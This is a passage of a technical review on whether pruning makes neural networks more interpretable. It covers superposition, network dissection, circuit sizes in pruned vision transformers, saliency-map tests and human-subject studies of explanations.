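| Digit classifier (Han and colleagues) | 267,000 | 22,000 | 6 hours |
| ResNet-50 (Frankle and Bau) | 25.6 million | 4.3 million | 149 eight-hour days |
| AlexNet (Han and colleagues) | 61 million | 6.7 million | 233 eight-hour days |
| LLaMA, largest version (Sun and colleagues) | 65 billion | about 33 billion | over 3,000 years of eight-hour days |

These times cover only looking at each number once, without working out how the numbers interact. Pruning ResNet-50 saves a reader about two years of eight-hour days but still leaves more than anyone would try to read. A patient person could read the whole digit classifier in a day, but they probably wouldn't understand it by the end of that day.

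### Can a capable network have a short description?

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that better compression would make networks understandable. They argue that understanding has so far required a compact description, and that networks that perform hard tasks may not have one.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs a vast number of rules with a heavy tail. However many a player learns, the rest still contain much of what is needed to play well, so a short approximation plays badly.

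They write that researchers cannot readily compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed versions are not "in any meaningful sense human understandable". They add that researchers cannot readily compress the "somewhat trivial" networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form people can read.

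Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts can't be derived from a general principle, so a network that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the training procedure instead, which practitioners understand and which fits in under 100 lines of code.

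The argument is persuasive about whole networks. If a task needs 100,000 separate numbers, nobody will hold a complete account of it in their head, and pruning can't change that without losing accuracy. But a network that is hard to compress could still be readable in pieces, if its pieces meant something on their own. Everyone understands "clowns often hold balloons", although nobody can derive it from something shorter. An encyclopaedia is also long and hard to compress, and people read it one article at a time. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet.

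### Cats, cars and the pruning score

Pruning doesn't select for neurons with a clear meaning, so those that remain can still be hard to interpret. For example, a neuron might add up three inputs, weighted 0.9 for cats, 0.8 for cars and 0.05 for dogs. Magnitude pruning removes the dog weight. This barely changes the neuron's behavior, which helps preserve accuracy, but the neuron still mixes cats with cars. An activation of about 0.8 could mean an unmistakable car (0.8 × 1) or a slightly less obvious cat (0.9 × 0.89).

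Wanda doesn't help. If the dog input is typically 20 times as strong as the other two, the scores are 0.9 for cats, 0.8 for cars and 1.0 for dogs, so Wanda removes the car weight and the neuron now mixes cats with dogs. Both methods estimate how much a weight affects the neuron's output, and neither uses information about what the inputs represent. To get a neuron for cats alone, someone would have to delete a weight that the network relies on.

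In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a real neuron of this kind in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images they generated to activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property that all of these share.

Neurons with several meanings also make weights harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and a reader can't consider them separately. Counting the weights that survive pruning therefore understates how much there is to interpret.

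### Superposition

Olah and colleagues also proposed why these neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels below windows. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition. Cars and dogs seldom occupy the same spot in a photograph, so a later layer could still tell them apart, and the network would need one fewer neuron.

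In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to store five features of differing importance in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions in the plane pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

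A simplified calculation shows why rarity matters. Each direction has length 1, and the network detects a feature by computing how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If only one feature is present, its own direction gives 1, the two neighbouring directions give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU sets the values for the other four features to zero, leaving only the correct one.

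Errors can occur when two features are present and their directions lie on either side of a third. Each of the two gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is too small to remain after the subtraction. The absent feature between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which is large enough to remain. The output therefore omits both features that are present and includes one that is not. If each feature appears independently in a tenth of inputs, only about 8 per cent of inputs contain two or more, so storing all five can still be worthwhile. Each of the two numbers used to store them helps to store at least four features, so neither number has a single meaning.

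A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Larger layers can therefore save much more by letting features share neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rare features are well suited to sharing because they are seldom active at the same time.

If superposition is common, pruning may make networks harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks roughly simulate much larger ones in which far fewer concepts share neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a hypothetical larger network with one concept per neuron. On this account, compression makes the network obscure. Removing filters would leave less room for concepts and could force more of them to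 share neurons. Removing individual weights leaves the number of neurons unchanged, so its predicted effect is less clear. Frankle and Bau list a similar concern as another of their hypotheses, although in their tests pruning individual weights neither helped nor hurt interpretability until accuracy fell.

*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result showing that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has more neurons than features.

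### Are neurons really so tangled?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this interpretation of it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata writes that no later neuron reads the supposed hidden car signal, and that most apparent mixtures arise when neurons come to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" in text came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. Preliminary audits of one language model suggest that about 90 per cent of neurons, with positive and negative activations counted separately, have one main function.

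Cammarata also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. If pruned networks behave the same way, pruning would blur distinctions between similar things without making one neuron respond to both cats and cars. However, these networks were trained at their small sizes rather than pruned to them.

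Part of the disagreement is about how to judge what a neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a language model's output. One neuron has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated: it promotes the word "John" when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

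This is good evidence that neurons in current language models are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single dominant role but some are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, still report that many features found as directions across several neurons are substantially cleaner than individual neurons.

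Even when its neurons are clean, a network can still be too large to understand. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person examining one neuron per second would need about ten eight-hour days to get through a single token in the largest model.

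Researchers can remove far more of a network when they study one behaviour at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how an 8-billion-weight Llama model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their effect on that choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and held the rest at their average values. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each word position, were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Ordinary pruning can't remove as much, because it has to keep the weights needed for all of the network's tasks.

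## What measurements inside pruned networks show

To study whether pruning makes networks easier to understand, most researchers measure a proxy before and after pruning, such as the number of neurons that respond to a nameable concept, without testing whether people understand the networks better. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally-grounded evaluation. The results depend on which proxy researchers measure and which unpruned network they use for comparison.

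### Neurons that match a word

Frankle and Bau used network dissection, a method that labels neurons automatically, to test their three hypotheses: that pruning helps interpretability, hurts it, or makes no difference until accuracy falls.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, started from a collection of images in which people had marked over a thousand concepts, mostly pixel by pixel: objects, parts of objects, materials, colours and so on. The method takes one filter of an image network at a time, which it calls a unit, and finds where that unit is most active, meaning the top 0.5 per cent of all locations in all the images. It then compares this region with the region that people marked for each concept:

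overlap score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

A unit whose active region coincided exactly with the marked lamps would score 1 for "lamp". Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04 for some concept, and Frankle and Bau raised the threshold to 0.05. Even the higher threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share slightly less than a tenth of their pixels.

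*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is given without justification, and that only a small fraction of units pass it even in the network with the best results. The low threshold is easier to defend than it looks, because a unit marks only its top 0.5 per cent of locations. If a concept fills 5 per cent of the images, a unit whose marked locations all fall within the concept still scores only about 0.1. The paper's more serious objection is that a match does not show what the network does with the unit.

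Bau and colleagues had people check the automatic names for units in the image classifier AlexNet. For units the raters could interpret in the last filter layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

In one experiment, researchers blended the 256 units of an AlexNet layer into 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer could exactly undo. The network could still compute everything it had computed before, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. The rotation therefore preserved the information a computer could use but removed most of the concepts a person could name by looking at individual units.

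Frankle and Bau applied the method to ResNet-50, removing a fifth of the remaining weights at a time and retraining after each round. They examined the 2,048 units in the last group of layers. The number of units with a name, and the number of different concepts among those names, stayed level until 16.8 per cent of the weights remained. Below that, both declined gradually, as did accuracy. All three networks they trained behaved this way. (The paper's abstract puts the turning point later, after more than 90 per cent of the weights have gone. The paper also describes removing the weights with the "highest magnitudes", a slip for the lowest.)

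The result supports the hypothesis that pruning and interpretability are unrelated. Pruning did not make the units harder to interpret or increase the number that could be named. Because it removed individual weights, all 2,048 units remained. Frankle and Bau note that removing whole filters might have had a different effect.

### A control for retraining

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) compared pruned and retrained versions of a network with the original and with an unpruned copy that received the same retraining. The copy served as a control because further training changes a network even without pruning. The network, DeiT-III, is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

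Zhang pruned it mainly with Wanda, to 70 and 90 per cent sparsity, and trained each version for two more passes through the training images. The original was right on 83.7 per cent of the validation photographs, the unpruned copy on 81.6, and the pruned networks on 80.4 and 61.5. Retraining alone thus accounts for 2.1 of the 3.3 points between the original and the 70 per cent network. (Zhang also retrained some pruned networks to imitate the original's outputs instead of the correct labels.)

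The evaluation covers five levels, from the weights to the input image:

| Level | Measure | Original | Retrained, not pruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap (higher is simpler) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | How well one neuron separates a class (higher is simpler) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | The same, for one feature | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not measured |
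| Circuits for one class | Share of all nodes (lower is simpler) | 15.0% | 0.24 points above the original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Saliency maps | Advantage over a random order of pixels (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

### Weights that fall into groups

Pruning made only the weights simpler. The modularity gap measures how cleanly neurons split into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. An algorithm divides the neurons of one component into 12 groups. Each group's share is the fraction of its total connection strength that leads to other groups. For example, if the total is 10 and 4 of that leads to other groups, the share is 0.4. The cut is the sum of all 12 shares, and it is low when the groups are nearly separate.

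Networks with fewer connections are easier to split, so a low cut alone is weak evidence of structure. Zhang therefore randomly shuffled all the weights, including zeros, measured the cut again, and subtracted the real cut from the shuffled one. This gap doubled at 70 per cent sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90 per cent. Most of the added structure comes from which weights were removed. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights among the surviving positions, the gap at 70 per cent was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

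Earlier evidence on weights is more mixed. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that pruned networks often split more cleanly than all 320 of their shuffled copies but remain "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of ten networks trained on small colour photographs split less cleanly than all their shuffled copies. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), whose measure Zhang adapted, found in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that pruning made multilayer perceptrons easier to split, but brought no improvement over the shuffled copies in small convolutional networks.

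Modular weights would help a reader if each group of neurons did one job, because the reader could then study the groups separately. The cut uses only the strengths of connections, not what any neuron responds to, so it can't show whether each group does one job.

### Circuits compared at equal fidelity

A circuit gets closer to what a reader wants to know. For the class "American alligator", Zhang looks for a small circuit that reproduces the network's decision about whether a photograph shows an alligator, with all other nodes held at their averages. The network has 74,160 nodes. The search follows the approach of Gao and colleagues and learns which nodes to keep by minimising

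error in reproducing the decision + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the price of a node.

A circuit can always get smaller by reproducing the decision less well, so Zhang compares circuits only at the same fidelity. The measure is Cohen's κ:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the network answers "alligator" for 10 of 100 photographs, a circuit that never gives that answer agrees with the network on the other 90, but its κ is 0 because that much agreement is expected by chance. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the networks' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their κ was no higher. The original network's alligator circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the lowest was 0.68, so trimming shrank the original's circuit from 16.7 to 15.8 per cent of the nodes.

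Over 100 classes, circuits in the original network held an average of 15.0 per cent of the nodes, or about 11,000. Circuits in the four networks pruned with Wanda were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or about 420 to 620 nodes. Part of this growth is attributable to retraining, since in a separate control comparison retraining alone added 0.24 points and pruning added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. Pruning also did not separate the circuits of different classes. Nodes that appear in at least nine tenths of the circuits made up 2.7 per cent of the network before pruning and 2.8 to 3.1 per cent after it.

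The evidence that pruning failed to shrink the circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarged them. Replacing switched-off nodes with their average activations may disturb a pruned network more than an unpruned one. When Zhang instead used the nodes' activations on other images, the 70 per cent network's circuits were still larger than the original's, but the 90 per cent network's were not clearly different in size.

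The search's treatment of normalisation also affects the results. Transformers rescale their activations at many points, so if most nodes are off, the rescaling amplifies the few that are on, and those few can have the effect of many. Zhang blocked this amplification. Without the block, the circuits of a 90 per cent network were 2.3 points smaller than the original's, though the margin of error included no difference. The order of the training images also had an effect, and showing all the alligators first changed a difference of 1.5 points to 6.1.

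### The same circuits, counted in weights

Pruning leaves fewer weights in a class's circuit because it leaves fewer in the whole network. Of every 100 weights in the original network, an average of 22.8 feed the nodes of a class's circuit. Pruning to 70 per cent sparsity leaves 30 of the 100, and the circuit has 24.2 per cent of those, or about 7.3. At 90 per cent sparsity, it has 24.9 per cent of the remaining 10, or about 2.5. If Zhang had counted weights instead of nodes, these 3-fold and 9-fold reductions would have made pruning look like a great success, even though the circuit's share of the network's weights rose slightly.

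Zhang counts nodes because they are the units a reader has to interpret. That seems right, although the weights also matter somewhat. Someone who already knew what each node represents would still need to learn how the nodes affect one another, and fewer weights would mean fewer connections to check. But the network's main layers have 84.9 million weights, so a circuit shrinks from roughly 19 million weights to 2 million, which is still too many for anyone to read.

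### Putting weights back

Measuring circuit size is of little use if the search produces circuits that the network doesn't depend on. To test whether the network did depend on them, Zhang pruned the original network to 70 per cent sparsity in one step, without retraining, and then restored some of the deleted weights for one class at a time.

Accuracy on alligators fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Restoring weights that connect nodes within the alligator circuit brought it back to 92. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit, an average of 3.6 per cent of the weights in the main layers, undid 93 per cent of the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42 per cent. Restoring weights picked by the best of several formulas for finding those that matter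 to a class undid 65 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the original network's circuits contain what each class depends on. Zhang didn't run the test on circuits found in pruned networks. The circuits are also not unique. Two searches on the same network, with the images in the same order, produced circuits of similar size that overlapped by only about 65 per cent, so each circuit is one of several possible accounts of the decision.

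### Neurons and saliency maps

Whether pruning appears to make neurons more or less specific to a class can depend on which unpruned network is used for comparison. For each class, Zhang took the 50 neurons in the last layer with the most influence on that class and measured how well each one's activation separates its photographs from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in a copy retrained without pruning, and 0.791 after pruning to 70 per cent. Retraining therefore caused the loss, and pruning recovered part of it. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, retraining also made neurons less specific, but pruning made them slightly worse.

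Heavy pruning can improve a saliency map's score on a standard test without improving the map. The test deletes pixels in the order the map ranks them and averages the network's confidence in its answer over the whole process. A low score should mean that the map has found the pixels that matter. The score fell from 0.216 in the original network to 0.084 in the 90 per cent network, but deleting pixels in random order gave 0.394 and 0.093 respectively. The pruned network loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted, and its maps hardly beat chance. It is also fragile to internal changes. With a random tenth of its nodes held at their averages, the original kept 76 per cent of its accuracy, while the 90 per cent network kept 2 per cent.

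### Studies that found gains

Two studies from 2025 reached more favourable conclusions about light and moderate pruning. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ten classes of photographs. They pruned up to 70 per cent of its weights using the lottery-ticket procedure. Accuracy stayed between 83 and 86 per cent throughout.

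Suwal and colleagues produced two kinds of saliency map. One measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, and the other adds up such effects along a path from a blank image to the photograph. Both kinds concentrated on fewer pixels after 10 to 20 per cent pruning. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, accuracy fell faster in pruned networks, which they count as greater faithfulness. This gain peaked at 20 per cent pruning for the simple maps and at 50 to 70 per cent for the path-based maps.

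They report no comparison with a random order of pixels, so the fragility that Zhang found could explain part of the gains. It would better explain the gains at heavy pruning than those at light pruning. Copies of Zhang's transformer with up to half their weights removed were no more sensitive to random deletion than the unpruned copy, and their saliency scores were no better.

Suwal and colleagues also grouped small crops of images by the activations they produce, to see which visual patterns the network uses for the class "parachute". They judged these patterns by eye. In the unpruned network, the patterns were distinctive, mostly bright canopies against clear sky. Pruning by 10 to 20 per cent largely preserved these patterns but did not improve them. From 30 per cent, they began to mix parachutes with water and unrelated textures, and at 70 per cent most were mixed or irrelevant, although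 accuracy had hardly changed.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared two convolutional networks with two vision transformers by measuring how much of a saliency map falls inside a human-drawn outline of the object. Accuracy and map scores both improved at 15 per cent sparsity in ResNet-18 and at 25.8 per cent in ResNet-50. These levels are "sweet spots", a term from Weber and colleagues' work on another convolutional network. Among the transformers, Swin improved on some measures at 50 per cent sparsity but got worse on another, and ViT-B-32 had no sweet spot. As accuracy fell with heavier pruning, map scores mostly held up or rose in the convolutional networks and mostly fell in the transformers.

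A map that stays inside the object's outline matches a person's idea of where to look, but that doesn't make it faithful to the network. Cassano and colleagues show a photograph of a fish that the unpruned ResNet-50 labels a sturgeon. With more pruning, the label changes to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon, and the maps shift from the fish's body towards its scaly texture and a net. If the pruned network relies on scales and netting, a map that highlights them is faithful, even though its score drops.

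### Did they retrain an unpruned network?

Neither of these two studies controlled for the amount of training. The omission matters most for Cassano and colleagues, who repeat the full training schedule after each round of pruning, continuing from the current weights. Their pruned networks have therefore trained for longer than the unpruned ones, and the extra training could by itself produce a sweet spot where accuracy and map scores rise together.

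von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, show how large this effect can be. They pruned the image classifier GoogLeNet in three ways and retrained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Their best network had lost 60 per cent of its weights and was right on 72.3 per cent of images. The standard network's accuracy was about 70.3 per cent, judging by their other figures, so pruning seems to have helped. But when they gave an unpruned GoogLeNet 50 more epochs, it reached 72.1 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training.

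They report this control for accuracy only. For interpretability, they used an automatic score that estimates how easily an observer could tell which images activate a unit. The score had almost no correlation with the share of weights removed (0.09). It was also high for networks with an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing. This is possible because a unit can respond very reliably to one colour even in a network that gets everything wrong. A high score is therefore no sign that anyone could explain a correct decision.

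The missing control matters less for Frankle and Bau, and probably for Suwal and colleagues. Both studies used the lottery-ticket reset, so a pruned network keeps little or none of its earlier training, and the original is a reasonable comparison. Retraining a few unpruned networks would still have shown how much the scores vary between training runs. Suwal and colleagues don't report this variation, and some of their gains are small.

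The studies give good evidence of simplification only in the weights, and only for some types of network. Pruning did not reduce the number of nodes in circuits. Single units became no easier to name in ResNet-50 or GoogLeNet, and neurons in the vision transformers showed no consistent gain over those in the retrained copy. Autoencoder features became slightly less specific to a class in both transformers. Light pruning may improve saliency maps in convolutional networks, but nobody has yet shown this by comparison with an unpruned network given the same training, and heavy pruning damages the maps.

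### Explanations written before pruning

Engineers often prune a network that researchers have already studied, and may want to keep the existing explanations. In Frankle and Bau's experiment, after 89 per cent of the weights were pruned, nearly 80 per cent of the units that originally had a name still had one, and about 70 per cent of those had the same name. So only a little over half of the original names were still right, although the total number of nameable units had changed much less. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) likewise shows compressed networks that still recognise a cat or a sofa but produce different saliency maps, and proposes a training penalty to keep the maps the same.

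Pruning can reverse a circuit's effect in a language model while leaving the circuit in place, so checking that the circuit is still there does not show that it still works. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small model GPT-2 should rate "Mary" as more likely than "John", and it picks the right name in 94.8 per cent of such sentences. Earlier research had traced this choice to a circuit of 26 attention heads, the separate channels within the attention component. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of the model's neurons and left all 26 heads untouched. The heads that normally copy "Mary" then attended mainly to "John", and the model picked the right name only 17.7 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

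Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, can miss such a reversal. This model had a perplexity of 75, while one with random attention heads removed had a perplexity of 140 but got the names right more often. Both were far worse than the unpruned model, whose perplexity was below 12. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain the pruned models, and few engineers would release either one as it was.

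Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on three small language models before and after pruning and looked for matching features. After Wanda removed half the weights of a Llama model, 71 per cent of the features still had a match. Rarely active features survived best. In a Gemma model with 30 per cent of its weights removed, 85 per cent of the least frequently active fifth of features had a match, compared with only 35 per cent of the most frequently active fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and spares specialised ones.

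The high match rates after pruning probably depend on both autoencoders having had the same starting point. When two autoencoders were trained on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4 per cent of the features matched. A rarely active feature gets little training, so it could stay close to where it began in both autoencoders. Matched features also had no more effect on the model's output than unmatched ones.

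Borobia and colleagues also tested an autoencoder made for the unpruned Gemma 3 on a version with half its weights removed by Wanda. It missed 2.4 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 1.1 per cent before pruning. They conclude that engineers can keep using such autoencoders after pruning. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so it could no longer predict text. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activations well even when the model has stopped working, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that old explanations of the model's behaviour still apply.

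Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar split in two models that answer questions about images. After Wanda removed half the weights from the parts that process the image, the most important components were largely the same. More than 90 per cent of the features counted as shared between the pruned and unpruned versions, but the directions representing them had turned. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the average similarity was 0.47 in one model and 0.10 in the other. As with Bau and colleagues' rotated layer, a direction named before pruning would often point somewhere else afterwards.

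## How people fare with explanations of pruned networks

Researchers who test explanations on people, rather than by counting units or nodes, set quite different tasks, and an explanation can work well for one task and badly for another.

### What researchers ask people to do

The easiest test is to ask people which of two explanations they prefer, or to have them rate one for clarity or trust. Their answers matter if the aim is for people to accept a system, but they don't show that anyone understood the explanation. Someone may prefer a heat map that covers the whole dog simply because they expect a good explanation to highlight the dog.

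In a naming test, participants see only the part of a photograph that an explanation marks as important and say what it shows. Their answers can be scored as right or wrong. If they name it correctly, the marked part contains something recognisable, but they may still not know what the network did with it.

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, comes closer to testing understanding. *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers* used it to compare five image classifiers that explain a decision by pointing to learned example patches, called prototypes. Participants correctly predicted 85 to 96 per cent of decisions for four of the classifiers, but only 49 per cent for the fifth, ProtoPool, in which one prototype can belong to several classes. A rating of how attractive the patches looked could easily have missed this problem.

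Asking people to predict a classifier's output is a flawed test of an explanation, because they can often predict an accurate classifier without one by doing its task themselves. If the photograph shows a church, "church" is a good guess. Barez and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score that people achieve without the explanation. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) avoids the problem by having participants choose which of three networks will be most accurate on new data. All three make the same predictions on the inputs shown, but for different reasons, so only the explanations can help people choose.

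Researchers can also show people a wrong output and see whether they correct it. This is close to what a doctor needs from a diagnostic system. But a failure to correct the output is harder to interpret, because the participant may have understood the model and not noticed that the case was unusual.

### Do shorter explanations help?

Much of the interest in pruning is based on the assumption that people cope better with fewer parts. Two large experiments tested this assumption, and neither used a neural network, which let the researchers change one property of an explanation at a time.

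Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule linked conditions, such as sunny weather, to kinds of food, such as spices or grains. Participants used the rules to choose a suitable food, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one condition would change the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks.

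Some rule sets had two lines and others had five or ten. Some defined one new concept, which other rules then used, and others defined three or five. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, while each extra line added about one second. Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no reliable effect on time. (The effect of length was statistically clear only for the medicines, judging by the paper's table of results, though its text names the food experiment.)

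None of these changes significantly affected how often people were right. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably made up for harder rules by taking longer. They also rated longer rule sets and those with more concepts as harder to use. Surprisingly, they were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out inside a long rule than when it had its own name and definition.

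The number of parts therefore matters less than how many of them a reader has to learn. By analogy, pruning single weights mostly reduces the number of lines a reader faces, rather than the number of concepts.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It used either two features or eight, and some participants could see the formula while others saw only its predictions. The models gave the same rounded predictions on typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

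In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's output best when they could see the two-feature formula. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with those who saw no formula.

Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. Participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have been more accurate if they had simply copied it. This was true even in the first experiment, where they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

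Participants then saw a deliberately odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The exception was an experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before encountering the model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

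This is strong evidence against judging interpretability by a single test, since the same formula made people better at prediction and worse at catching errors. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation affected people's performance on another task, recognising the more accurate model. Shorter explanations do seem to save time and make a model easier to predict, at least when the whole model fits on a screen, but pruned networks are far too large for that.

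### Heat maps from a pruned classifier

In *Less Is More*, the study from which Cassano and colleagues took the term "sweet spot", Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed people explanations of pruned networks. They started with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million weights, and trained it further on ten classes of photographs, including dogs, churches, chainsaws and parachutes, until it classified 97 per cent of the test images correctly. They then removed the smallest weights in each layer and retrained the network, producing versions with compression rates of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. People saw explanations from all of these versions except the one with rate 16.

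These rates apply only to the convolutional layers, which contain the filters. In the standard VGG-16 design, those layers hold about 14.7 million weights, roughly a tenth of the total, and three large layers at the end hold the rest. Rate 2 therefore removes about 5 per cent of the network's weights, although Merkle and colleagues describe the result as a network with half the parameters. Even at rate 32, about 90 per cent of all the weights remain. The study therefore provides little evidence about networks that are heavily pruned as a whole, although it does test heavy pruning of the filters.

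The explanations were saliency maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. With Aₖ as the map that filter k in that layer produces, Grad-CAM first calculates how much each filter matters to the score y for a class, such as "parachute":

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the effect on the score of a tiny change in the filter's activation at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. So αₖ is the filter's average effect. Grad-CAM then adds up the filters' maps, weighted by these effects, and sets negative totals to zero:

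heat map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a filter for curved edges has an activation of 4 at the top of a photograph and an α of 0.5, and a filter for grass has an activation of 2 at the bottom and an α of −0.3. The total is 4 × 0.5 = 2 at the top and 2 × −0.3 = −0.6 at the bottom, which is set to 0. When the map is enlarged and laid over the photograph, it is red on the parachute at the top and blue on the grass at the bottom.

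The heat map shows a viewer where the evidence for "parachute" was, but not what it was. Two other filters, for bright cloth and blue sky, each with an activation of 2 and an α of 0.5 at the top, would also give a total of 2 and the same red patch. The map also doesn't show that the grass counted against "parachute", because negative totals look the same as no effect.

### Which map seems more reasonable?

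Merkle and colleagues collected 37,500 answers on Mechanical Turk in three rounds. In the first round, participants gave 10,000 answers comparing maps from the unpruned network with maps from a pruned one. They chose the algorithm that seemed more reasonable or said that both were equally reasonable. For heat maps at compression rate 2, participants saw no difference in 39 per cent of answers. In 53.4 per cent of the rest, they favoured the pruned network. At rate 32, they favoured the unpruned network in 52.9 per cent of the answers that gave a preference.

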